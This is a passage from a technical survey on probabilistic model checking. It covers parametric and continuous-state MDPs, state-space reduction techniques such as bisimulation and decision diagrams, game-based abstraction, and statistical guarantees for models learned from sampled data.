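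The interpretations can also differ if a probability has no positive lower bound. Suppose we know only that $p > 0$ in the five-state example. If $p$ is fixed, always playing t reaches Goal with probability 1. If nature can choose $p$ anew at each visit to T, it can use 1/4 on the first, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The probability of ever succeeding is then at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. With a positive lower bound, even 0.001, the run succeeds with probability 1 under both interpretations.

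Static uncertainty does not by itself link the transition probabilities of different states. Even if nature has to fix the die in each position of First Orchard once and for all, it can still choose different dice for different positions. A multi-environment MDP can model a single unknown die used in every position. It is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, from which nature picks one at the start. Memory then becomes useful, because earlier throws give evidence about which die is probably in use. This makes the model harder to analyse. With arbitrarily many environments, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment.

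### Parametric models with continuous states

The methods above need a finite number of states, but a robot's position or speed can take infinitely many values. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives algorithms for checking parametric MDPs whose states and actions may be continuous, and for finding suitable parameter values. Earlier work on infinite parametric models covered only properties with a step limit.

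Their running example is a position $s$ on a line. While $s$ is between 0 and 100, each step changes it to

$$s' = s + a + u_1 + u_2 \cdot r,$$

where the controller chooses $a$ between 0 and 0.6, and $r$ is a random number drawn uniformly from −0.75 to 0.25. The unknown parameters $u_1$ and $u_2$ both lie between −1 and 1. The task is to find the parameter values for which some policy moves the position from between 2 and 3 to at least 90 with probability 0.9 or more.

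Mallik and Žikelić make the parameters part of the state. Each parameter starts at its unknown value and never changes, so the result is an MDP without parameters. Existing proof methods for continuous systems then apply. These use supermartingales, which are functions of the state whose expected value never increases from one step to the next.

Certificates for upper bounds on reachability in finite MDPs rely on the same principle. They list a number for each state, and in a continuous model a formula replaces this list. If the formula is never negative and is at least 1 in every failure state, its value in the initial state is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

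The algorithm finds such formulas by assuming they are polynomials and solving for the coefficients with a constraint solver. For synthesis, it splits the parameter space into regions where the requirement holds and regions where it fails, as the methods for finite models do. A prototype handled several random walks with continuous states.

The algorithm also gives the policy as a polynomial in the parameters, so an operator who knows the parameter values when the system runs can substitute them to obtain a concrete controller. A robust policy does not require them, because the same policy has to work for every possible value.

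## Reducing and abstracting very large models

A polynomial certificate can cover infinitely many states with a single formula, but the standard algorithms for finite models store at least one number per state. They fail when a model has too many states, which happens quickly because each new component multiplies the number of states. This growth is called state explosion. Some methods for handling it shrink the model without changing the answer, while others compute lower and upper bounds on the answer.

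### How components multiply the states

In First Orchard, each additional tree multiplies the number of fruit arrangements by five and adds a face to the die. The same count that gives 22,469 states for four trees gives these numbers for other versions of the game:

| Trees | States | Memory for one 8-byte value per state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 629 | 5 kB |
| 4 | 22,469 | 180 kB |
| 8 | 21,874,949 | 175 MB |
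| 12 | 18,554,687,429 | 148 GB |

*Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020) explains why large models are a worse problem for probabilistic model checking than for ordinary model checking. An ordinary model checker can look for a single bad path while it explores, and stop when it finds one. A probabilistic model checker usually has to store all states and transitions first, and then one or more lists with a value for every state.

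Memory is the harder limit because a user can wait longer but cannot easily add hundreds of gigabytes. Under a strict time limit, however, solvers run out of time first. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* compared solvers for stochastic games with a limit of 10 minutes and 8 GB, and found that 24 runs exceeded the time limit while only one ran out of memory.

How a tool stores each state also affects how much memory it needs. Storm packs the variables into as few bits as possible, and 18 bits are enough for a state of First Orchard. The original engine of Momba, a Python library, uses at least 16 bytes per variable, or 96 bytes for the same state.

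### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram saves memory by storing repeated parts of a table only once. Suppose two coins lie on a table, and each step tosses the second coin but leaves the first alone. We write a state as two bits $ab$, one for each coin. The transition matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0.5\\0&0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

with rows and columns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11.

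A multi-terminal binary decision diagram stores this matrix as a graph of yes-or-no tests whose leaves hold numbers. To look up an entry, we start at the top node, which tests $a$, the first coin's value before the step. The next node tests $a'$, the same coin's value after the step. If the two values agree, the branch ends at the leaf 0.5, and otherwise at the leaf 0. The entry does not depend on the second coin, so no node tests it. The diagram stores all 16 entries using three test nodes and two leaves.

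The saving grows with the model. If a step tosses one coin and leaves 20 others unchanged, the matrix has about 2.1 million rows and 4.2 million non-zero entries. The diagram needs three test nodes for each of the 20 unchanged coins and two leaves, 62 nodes in all. It stays this small only if it tests each coin's value before the step and its value after the step consecutively. A diagram that tested the 20 values before the step and then the 20 values after it would have to distinguish $2^{20}$ combinations halfway down, which takes more than a million nodes.

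For First Orchard, Volk and colleagues report that Storm stores the 44,954 transitions in a diagram of 946 nodes and the set of reachable states in one of 88 nodes.

Diagrams work poorly when a model contains many different numbers, because each number needs its own leaf. Value iteration produces many different numbers even in regular models. Hahn and Hartmanns give the example of a seven-state model of a protocol that assigns network addresses. After five rounds, all seven states have different values, so storing the values in a diagram saves no memory. PRISM's default engine therefore stores the transitions in a diagram and the values in an ordinary array, which still has an entry for every state.

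Hahn and Hartmanns's own method avoids this array. A diagram records only which states are reachable and how many predecessors each one has. The tool then explores the model again with ordinary data structures. It applies state elimination, the technique for parametric chains, to each state as soon as it has explored all of that state's predecessors, so it keeps few states in memory at any time.

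### Bisimulation and partition refinement

In a Markov chain, a bisimulation is an equivalence relation in which related states have the same labels and the same probability of entering each equivalence class. In an MDP, each action of a state must have a counterpart in every related state with the same probability of entering each class. Merging each class into a single state gives a smaller model called the quotient. Katoen, Kemna and colleagues (2007) note in *Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking* that a Markov chain and its quotient satisfy the same PCTL and PCTL* formulas.

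Partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them:

1. Group the states by their labels.
2. For each action in each state, list the probabilities of entering the current groups.
3. Split every group so that only states with the same set of lists stay together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group splits.

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, describe PRISM's implementation for Markov chains, which works in this way.

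In the 90-state version of First Orchard, the algorithm starts with 2 states in which the players have won, 8 in which the raven has won, and 80 others. The first round splits off 8 states that lead directly to a win and 8 that lead directly to a loss. The next round separates states by their chances of entering these new groups. For example, if one piece of fruit is left and the raven is one step away, the next throw leads to the "win" group with probability 1/2 and to the "loss" group with probability 1/4.

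The algorithm ends with 25 groups. Some of the merging comes from symmetry, since two apples and one cherry are equivalent to one apple and two cherries. The rest comes from states with a single possible next step, which are bisimilar if they lead to the same group, whether the die showed a fruit or the raven. The same count for the full game gives 958 groups, which agrees with the 95% reduction that Volk and colleagues report.

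If only one formula needs to be checked, the algorithm can start with larger groups of states. Katoen and colleagues ignore labels that the formula does not use. For an unbounded "until", they also first merge all states that satisfy it with probability 0 into one group and all states that satisfy it with probability 1 into another.

Bisimulation requires exactly equal probabilities, so a tiny measurement error can prevent two states from merging. If two relays have measured loss rates of 0.1 and 0.10001, their states are not bisimilar. Conversely, two states may be bisimilar only because their estimated probabilities happen to agree. Fatmi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter relation that is robust to small changes in the probabilities, and have implemented it in PRISM.

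### Symmetry and independent steps

Partition refinement usually requires building the complete model before reducing it. Dehnert, Katoen and Parker avoid this in *SMT-Based Bisimulation Minimisation of Markov Models* by using a constraint solver to extract the quotient directly from the model's description in the modelling language.

Symmetry reduction also avoids building the full model if some components are interchangeable. In First Orchard, a tool can sort the trees by their remaining fruit whenever it generates a state. Four trees then have 70 arrangements instead of 625, and twelve trees have 1,820 instead of about 244 million. The requirement must be symmetric too. To compute the probability of picking all the cherries, the tool has to keep the cherry tree separate, which gives 175 arrangements for four trees.

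Partial-order reduction exploits independent steps, whose order often does not matter. Suppose ten processes each toss one coin and then stop. Each process has either not tossed yet, tossed heads, or tossed tails, so the model has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states. If the processes always toss in the same order, only 2,047 states remain.

Fixing the order can change the answer if other choices depend on the outcome of a random step. Suppose one process tosses a coin and another chooses heads or tails. Both orders lead to the same four final states, but the maximum probability that the choice matches the coin is 1 if the toss comes first and 1/2 if the choice comes first. A tool that kept only the second order would return the wrong maximum. The conditions for partial-order reduction are stricter for probabilistic models than for ordinary ones because of this. Prototypes achieved large reductions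 on some models, but Hartmanns and colleagues note that no widely used probabilistic model checker offers the method.

### Essential states and the cost of reduction

The essential-states reduction removes non-essential states. A state is non-essential if, whatever the policy, every run from it reaches the same other state within a bounded number of steps. The tool can replace the earlier state with the later one.

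Most states that follow a throw in First Orchard have only one possible next state. Removing them leaves 6,789 of the 22,469 states: 3,120 positions before a throw, 3,040 states with a real choice of fruit, and 629 finished games. This shrinks the model less than bisimulation does, but the tool only has to follow the graph, without comparing probabilities.

Bisimulation can greatly reduce the size of a Markov chain, but it does not always save time. Katoen and colleagues used it to reduce their largest model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, from 2,464,168 states to 221. Checking the original model took 20.6 seconds, while computing the quotient took 4.2 seconds and checking it took almost no time. For a leader-election protocol, bisimulation reduced 196,622 states to 10 but saved no time, because computing the quotient took 175 milliseconds and checking the original took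 only 165.

In the 2026 comparison of algorithms on 80 benchmark instances, computing the bisimulation took more time than it saved in almost every case. The essential-states reduction considerably shortened the running time on many instances, but the tool solved one fewer instance with it.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Hartmanns and colleagues tested models with choices, where partition refinement must compare every action, and used an implementation based on decision diagrams. They also counted the work of minimisation separately for each property. A user who checks many properties of one model can compute the quotient once and reuse it, as long as it preserves all the labels those properties need. A 2025 workshop paper by Ahmed, Karami and others, cited in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026), is titled "Bisimulation minimisation still mostly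 speeds up probabilistic model checking".

Combining reductions can also be counterproductive. Katoen and colleagues point out that decision diagrams usually grow when a tool minimises the model, so a model with fewer states can take more memory.

Recent work tries to reduce models with less computation. *Using Splitter Ordering Heuristics to Improve Bisimulation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2025) speeds up partition refinement for models with choices. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) fixes the property first, then replaces certain sequences of steps in a Markov chain with single steps that preserve the property's probability. This method is often faster than Storm alone, especially for complex temporal-logic properties. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns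 and Modderman, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a related technique, path abstraction, is correct for reachability probabilities and expected rewards.

### Merging states that behave differently

Irregular models may have few bisimilar states. A tool can still shrink them by merging states with different behaviour, but it then has to decide what the merged state can do. Suppose it merges two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, in which a controller has these chances of reaching its goal:

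| State | Careful action | Careless action |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| $s_2$ | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Averaging the two rows gives 0.7 for the careful action, but this is unsafe because it assumes that runs enter the two states equally often. If every run enters $s_2$, the best possible result is 0.6.

Another idea is to build an MDP in which the merged state offers all four entries as actions. Its maximum is 0.8, but the controller can achieve this only in $s_1$, and it cannot choose its state. The minimum is 0.1, which is a valid lower bound but much too low, because it also assumes that the controller picks the worst action.

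Replacing a known probability with a free choice causes similar problems. In First Orchard, the players would win with probability 1 if they could choose each face of the die, and with probability 0 if an opponent chose it. The second result is a safe lower bound for the real game, but it is too loose to be useful.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, solve this problem by turning the merged model into a two-player stochastic game. One player, the selector, picks the original state that the merged state stands for. The controller then picks an action available in that original state, and the outcome follows the original probabilities. The controller always maximises. The value is 0.6 if the selector works against the controller and 0.8 if the selector helps. The true maximum lies between these bounds, whichever of the merged original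 states the run enters.

The small version of First Orchard shows how the bounds carry over to a whole model. Suppose the raven starts one step away, and the abstraction records only the total amount of fruit left. When two pieces are left, the winning probability is 1/2 if they are on different trees and 4/9 if they are on the same tree, so the abstraction gives the merged state bounds of 4/9 and 1/2. Each earlier position leads to the next smaller total with probability 3/4 and to a loss with probability 1/4. Multiplying by 3/4 twice gives bounds of 0.25 and 0.281 for the start. The true value is 13/48 ≈ 0.271.

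These bounds are enough to prove a winning probability of at least 0.2, but the abstraction is too coarse to prove one of at least 0.27. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) refines the abstraction automatically until the bounds are close enough. *MeGARA* (2014), which applies the idea to models with random delays, splits merged states where the choices behind the lower and upper bounds differ. In First Orchard, the selector picks "same tree" for the lower bound and "different trees" for the upper one. Splitting this merged state makes both bounds equal to 13/48.

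PRISM uses this kind of refinement to verify probabilistic timed automata, which are models with real-valued clocks. The clocks create infinitely many states, so a tool has to group the states before it can compute anything.

### Exploring only part of a model

Partial exploration keeps the original states but builds only those that matter for the answer. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a general framework. For a maximum reachability probability, one version works as follows:

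1. Give every target state the value 1 and every other state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Simulate a run from the initial state, adding new states to the model along the way. In each state, take an action with the highest upper bound.
3. Update the bounds of the visited states from those of their successors.
4. Search the explored part for end components and collapse them, as in interval iteration.
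5. Stop when the two bounds for the initial state differ by less than the allowed error.

Simulation is used only to choose which states to explore. The bounds come from the exact transition probabilities, so they are certain to hold, unlike a statistical estimate from sampled runs.

Suppose a device tries to send a message, each attempt fails with probability 0.1, and a billion states describe what happens after six failures. Only one run in a million reaches these states, so a tool can leave them unexplored and the bounds for the initial state will still differ by at most 10⁻⁶. The tool can also skip any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

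First Orchard is less suitable. Even a position with one full tree and three empty ones can occur before the raven moves. This happens if the first twelve throws show each of the three fruits from the empty trees four times, which has probability $34{,}650/6^{12} \approx 1.6 \cdot 10^{-5}$. That is too likely to ignore if the allowed error is $10^{-6}$.

On suitable models, partial exploration finishes within seconds where exhaustive methods run out of time or memory. But Hahn and Hartmanns note that such models are uncommon among existing case studies, and Hartmanns and colleagues add that the method can slow the analysis.

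### Models built from repeated parts

Compositional methods analyse the parts of a model separately and combine the results. Suppose a robot has to cross 100 identical floors, each with 1,000 states, one entrance and one exit. If the best policy crosses a floor with probability 0.99, it crosses all of them with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A tool can compute this by analysing one floor, without building the full 100,000-state model.

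*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (2023) extends this idea to parts with several entrances and exits. A string diagram describes how the parts fit together, whether one after another, side by side, or in a loop from an exit back to an entrance.

If a part has more than one exit, a single number is not enough to summarize it, because its best policy depends on the rest of the model. Suppose a robot on one floor of a building can reach the left exit with probability 0.9 or the right exit with probability 0.8. If it later succeeds with probability 0.5 from the left exit and 0.7 from the right, it should go right, which gives 0.56 instead of 0.45. If the later probabilities are swapped, it should go left.

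*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* solves this problem by treating the exits as separate objectives. The Pareto curve of a floor contains every useful trade-off between them, so the same curve can be used for all identical floors. But each additional exit adds an objective, so the method suits parts with few connections between them. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) uses string diagrams for goals that must recur infinitely often with probability 1, such as patrolling.

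Components that run in parallel are harder to separate because they can interact at every step. A tool can still use bisimulation to reduce each component on its own, because merging bisimilar states in one component does not change the behaviour of the whole system. If the tool reduces three components from 1,000 states each to 50, their combination has at most 125,000 states instead of a billion.

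### How large a model can be

Brázdil and colleagues put the practical limit of exhaustive value iteration at a few million states. The actual limit varies widely with the structure of the model and the tool. The 2023 competition report shows this for stochastic games, which generalise MDPs. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can store a game as decision diagrams or state by state, while Tempest, an extension of Storm, stores it state by state:

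| Game | States | PRISM-games, diagrams | PRISM-games, state by state | Tempest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe navigation | 17,052,941 | 111 s | over 10 min | over 10 min |
| Investors | 14,569,251 | 63 s | out of memory | 171 s |
| Hallway | 2,025,000 | 4 s | 50 s | 101 s |
| Avoid and find | 1,436,404 | 241 s | over 10 min | 13 s |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | over 10 min | over 10 min | 99 s |

Decision diagrams made the largest game solvable, but solving with them was far slower than using Tempest on a grid game with a tenth as many states. They also failed on ManyMec, an artificial model with many end components and only 75,002 states.

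All times in the table are for value iteration without a guaranteed error bound. No tool that guaranteed an error of at most 10⁻⁶ solved a game with more than 4,058,751 states within the limit.

Building a model is less often the obstacle. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* also measured how long tools take to generate the states of 204 benchmarks on a machine with 128 GB of memory. Storm's state-by-state engine succeeded on 202 of them within 30 minutes. Building a diagram first, then converting it, was worthwhile only for some of the larger models. An experimental parallel version of Momba on 16 cores was on average 9.1 times as fast as the sequential version.

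More demanding queries further reduce the size of model that can be checked. With six objectives, exhaustive model checking can fail even on models with a few hundred states, as it did in experiments by D'Argenio and colleagues.

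## Guarantees for models learned from data

The ranges in an interval MDP usually come from running the system many times and counting how often each transition occurs. Brázdil and colleagues give two reasons for sampling. The first is that the probabilities are known but the model is too large to analyse exhaustively, so a tool simulates it. This is statistical model checking in the narrow sense. The second is that the probabilities are unknown, so a tool has to estimate them from observed runs before it can check anything. Simulated runs are usually easy to produce, but runs of a real system often are not, so methods for unknown systems try to use few of them.

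### Simulating a known model

Take a Markov chain and a property with a step limit, such as reaching Goal within 100 steps. The simulator generates $k$ random runs and reports the fraction $\hat p$ that satisfy the property. It keeps only the current state in memory. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $\hat p$ is far from the true probability $p$:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

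runs are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 99% confidence, this gives $5.298/0.0002$, or 26,492 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% adds only about 11,500 runs, but reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. The number of states does not appear in the formula, just as the sample size of an opinion poll does not depend on the size of the country.

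A 99% confidence level means that if we repeated the whole simulation many times, at least 99% of the resulting intervals should contain $p$, whatever $p$ is. Some textbook formulas do not achieve their stated level. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) tests the usual normal-distribution interval on a chain in which a run earns a large reward with probability 1/1000 and nothing otherwise. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, because with probability $0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$ no run earns anything and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.

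Budde and colleagues also surveyed existing tools and found that, of the ten that let the user specify the error in a probability, only two used a method with a proven guarantee by default. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for probabilities, which contains every $p$ under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. At 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality.

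Expected rewards are harder, because a very rare run can have a very large reward. Upper bounds are possible in theory, given limits on the number of states, the rewards and the smallest probability. But for one chain with five states and rewards of at most 1, the construction has to allow for total rewards above 500 million, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of that figure. Budde and colleagues therefore compute only a guaranteed lower bound, which approaches the true value as the number of runs grows.

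### Choices and runs that may never end

Simulating an MDP requires a policy to choose the actions. PRISM's simulator chooses them uniformly at random. In the five-state example, this policy reaches Fail with probability 0.43, while the maximum over all policies is 0.5 and the minimum is 0. Brázdil and colleagues point out that simulating particular policies can only give a lower bound on the maximum. If the environment makes the choices and the target is a failure, the estimate makes the system look safer than it is. Sampling many policies, as D'Argenio and colleagues do, raises the lower bound but does not give an upper bound.

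Properties without a step limit are hard to check from sampled runs, even in Markov chains. A run can stop once it reaches the target. But if it has moved back and forth between two states for a long time, it may do so forever, or there may be an unlikely exit to the target that it has not taken yet. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which one such exit would raise the reachability probability from 0.5 to 1, however unlikely the exit is.

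Their solution needs a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every positive transition probability. If $p_{\min}=0.01$ and a state has an exit, a run that visits the state $n$ times misses the exit every time with probability at most $0.99^n$. After 500 visits to each of the two states, this probability is below 0.7%, and the simulator can stop the run. A run may pass through several sets of states that look like traps, so the algorithm requires more visits each time it finds a new one. Earlier methods fixed the length of the runs in advance from $p_{\min}$ and the number of states, which made the runs exponentially long.

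### From counts to an interval MDP

For an unknown MDP, most algorithms follow the same procedure:

1. Run the system and count how often each action was taken in each state, and how often it led to each successor.
2. Divide the allowed error probability $\delta$ among the $m$ transition probabilities to be estimated, for example $\delta/m$ each.
3. Compute a confidence interval for each of them. If action $a$ was taken $n$ times in $s$ and led to $s'$ in $k$ of these cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives
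$$\frac{k}{n}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$
4. Solve the resulting interval MDP for the lowest and highest possible value, $l$ and $u$.

The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is $\delta$. If all the intervals are right, the true MDP is one of those that the interval MDP allows. So, for a number of samples fixed in advance,

$$\Pr(l\le V\le u)\ge 1-\delta,$$

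where $V$ is the true optimal value. If $u-l\le 2\varepsilon$ as well, the midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of $V$ with this confidence. That is a PAC guarantee.

The probability in this statement is taken over the data. $V$ is fixed, but the bounds depend on the samples. In the statement "With 99% confidence, the failure probability is at most 0.001", 0.001 is a bound on the probability that a future run of the system fails, while 99% describes how reliably the procedure produces true statements. When maximising, the policy computed for the lower bound achieves at least $l$ in the true MDP with the same confidence. These guarantees assume that the system is an MDP with the recorded states and that its probabilities did not change while the data were collected.

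In the five-state example, three actions have two possible successors each, so one interval per action determines both probabilities. With $\delta=0.01$ shared among the three intervals, limiting each estimate's error to 0.01 requires 31,985 samples per action, or about 96,000 in total. If the estimates happen to equal the true probabilities, the maximum probability of reaching Fail is then bounded between 0.49 and 0.51.

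Dividing the allowed error probability among a million intervals instead of three would raise the requirement only to about 95,600 samples per action. The bigger difficulty is that every action needs that many samples, including actions in states the system rarely enters.

### How small errors grow

In the five-state example, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities led to an error of 0.01 in the result, but the error in the result can be much larger. Suppose a state leads to Goal with probability $g=0.001$, to Fail with probability $f=0.001$, and otherwise back to itself. Its value is $g/(g+f)=0.5$. If we know each exit probability only to within 0.001, the value could be anything from 0 (when $g=0$ and $f=0.002$) to 1 (when $g=0.002$ and $f=0$). By Hoeffding's inequality, even this accuracy takes about three million samples to reach with 99% confidence.

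To know the value to within 0.01, we need to know each exit probability to within 0.00002, since $0.00102/(0.00102+0.00098)=0.51$. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 7.5 billion samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval requires roughly 20 million, because it is narrower for rare events, whose counts vary less than those of events with probability near 1/2.

We can also follow each run until it leaves the state and record only where it went, instead of estimating the two exit probabilities separately. By the earlier calculation, 26,492 exits are enough, which takes about 13 million steps at 500 steps per exit.

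### Getting more from the same data

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, apply both ideas to whole models. They replace Hoeffding's inequality with tighter intervals and treat each suitable group of states as a single step from entrance to exit. They also avoid estimating probabilities that cannot affect the answer. For maximum reachability, these include the probabilities of actions that stay inside an end component, because collapsing the component removes those actions. States that graph analysis shows to have value 0 or 1 need no estimates either.

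Tighter intervals alone reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 1.3 on average. Combining them with the improvements that do not depend on a particular set of targets gave 1.75. Most of the gain came from ignoring what was irrelevant to the property in question, which is why it varied so much between models. In a test with sampled data, Meggendorfer and colleagues matched the precision of the older method with far fewer samples on most of nine benchmarks:

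| Benchmark | Samples, older method | Samples, improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf with deadline | 61,140 | 455 |
| Zeroconf | 8,880 | 112 |
| WLAN with deadline | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |
| Consensus | 5,520 | 754 |
| FireWire with deadline | 56,160 | 24,732 |

These experiments used the Wilson interval with continuity correction, which the paper describes as always reaching the stated confidence. Budde and colleagues later reported that it can fall slightly short of that confidence when the confidence level is high and the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Both conditions arise in large models, because each transition gets a tiny share of the allowed error and many transitions are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer, and it needed almost the same number of samples.

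### What must be known in advance

Most of these savings require knowing the graph of the MDP. A system is called a grey box if the possible successors of every action are known but their probabilities are not. In a black box the successors are unknown too, and the algorithm is given only a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the positive probabilities. In both settings, the algorithm can observe the current state and the available actions.

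Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Chemists often know bounds on reaction rates, which give a $p_{\min}$. For a component with an unknown error rate, it may be easier to list the possible events than to bound the probability of the rarest one.

Sampling can turn a black box into a grey box. The algorithm reserves part of $\delta$ for this purpose and computes lower bounds on the probabilities of the successors it has seen. Once these bounds add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, there can be no other successor, because its probability would be less than $p_{\min}$.

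Brázdil and colleagues proved that guarantees for unbounded reachability are possible in the black-box setting. Their model-free algorithm stores a few numbers per state and action and never estimates the transition probabilities. It updates a value only after collecting a very large number of samples. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) reports that, on a consensus protocol with 272 states, the algorithm would need about $10^{338}$ steps before its first update.

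Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by storing transition counts, which let an algorithm draw conclusions much sooner. Suppose an action was taken five times and led to Goal once and to a dead end four times. At 90% confidence, the probability of the dead end is at least $0.8-0.48=0.32$, so the action's value is at most 0.68. The algorithm counts all probability not yet accounted for as success in the upper bound and as failure in the lower bound. It uses these bounds to guide further sampling, as in the partial exploration of known models.

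They ran the algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 benchmarks, 11 MDPs and 5 stochastic games. These are some of the resulting widths of the interval $[l,u]$:

| Benchmark | States | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 498 | 0.00058 | 0.0086 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.0586 |
| Consensus | 272 | 0.00945 | 0.171 |
| WLAN | 2,954 | 0 | 0.8667 |
| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.0057 | 1 |

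The width was below 0.1 on every benchmark when the graph was known, but on only six when it was unknown. Without the graph, the algorithm learned nothing on five benchmarks. The exact widths may be inaccurate, because later researchers found that the original program divided the allowed error incorrectly.

### Why unbounded goals cannot be learned without such knowledge

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. They require an algorithm to find, in every MDP, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

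Consider two MDPs with the states $g$, $h$ and $q$. The run starts in $g$ and should eventually reach $h$. Both actions leave $g$ with probability $p$ and otherwise stay there. In one MDP, action $a_1$ leads to $h$ and $a_2$ leads to $q$; in the other, the two are swapped. A run can never get from $q$ to $h$. The argument has five steps:

1. In either MDP, always choosing the right action reaches $h$ with probability 1.
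2. With probability at least $(1-p)^N$, none of the $N$ samples shows an exit from $g$. The data then look the same in both MDPs.
3. A policy that reaches $h$ with probability $x$ in one MDP does so with probability $1-x$ in the other. For $\varepsilon<1/2$, no policy is near-optimal in both. Without an exit in the data, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of them.
4. Its overall failure probability in that MDP is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep this at or below $\delta$, it needs
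$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$
5. As $p$ tends to 0, this bound grows without limit. No number of samples chosen without knowledge of $p$ is enough for every MDP.

With $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 3,911 samples for $p=0.001$ and 3.9 million for $p=10^{-6}$. It holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state directly.

The proof extends to every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that a run can repeat any number of times while the outcome remains open. Labelling $g$ with this pattern, and $h$ and $q$ with suitable continuations, turns the formula into the same problem. The proof also applies to "never enter $q$" without changes to the MDPs. An LTL formula is therefore learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps always decides it.

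Yang and colleagues also ran several published reinforcement-learning algorithms on this example, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

They describe four ways around the result:

- Limit the goal to a fixed number of steps.
- Accept whatever precision the data support. The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues can be stopped at any time, but its interval may still be $[0,1]$.
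- Use more knowledge about the system, such as $p_{\min}$ or the time it takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. That time is generally as hard to compute as the answer itself.
- Replace the goal with a similar one that can be learned, for instance by discounting. The best policy for the new goal may then be a poor one for the original, as with the discounted version of the five-state example.

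In the pair of MDPs above, knowing the graph is enough to identify the right action. But the pair can be changed so that each exit can lead to either state, reaching $h$ with probability 0.9 under the better action and 0.1 under the other. The two MDPs then have the same graph, and the argument still applies. So we cannot determine in advance from the graph alone how many samples to take. An algorithm that knows the graph can still keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough, which will eventually happen.

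### Guarantees that hold while data arrive

Sampling until the interval is narrow enough can invalidate the confidence level, because a standard 99% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. An algorithm that computes an interval after 100 samples and again after 200 has two chances to be wrong. If it continues forever and uses the full $\delta$ each time, the standard intervals will at some point exclude the true probability with probability 1, at least for some probabilities and small enough $\delta$. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far sample averages deviate from the true mean as the sample grows.

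Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on unknown MDPs. They could not reliably make the programs themselves fail, probably because Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative. Ashok and colleagues had avoided the mistake in their proof by assigning half of $\delta$ to the first round of analysis, a quarter to the second, and so on. This is sound but wasteful, since it treats each round as a new experiment even though the rounds share most of their data.

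A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each sample, with

$$\Pr(p\in C_t\ \text{for all } t)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The words "for all $t$" are inside the probability, so the algorithm may stop whenever it likes.

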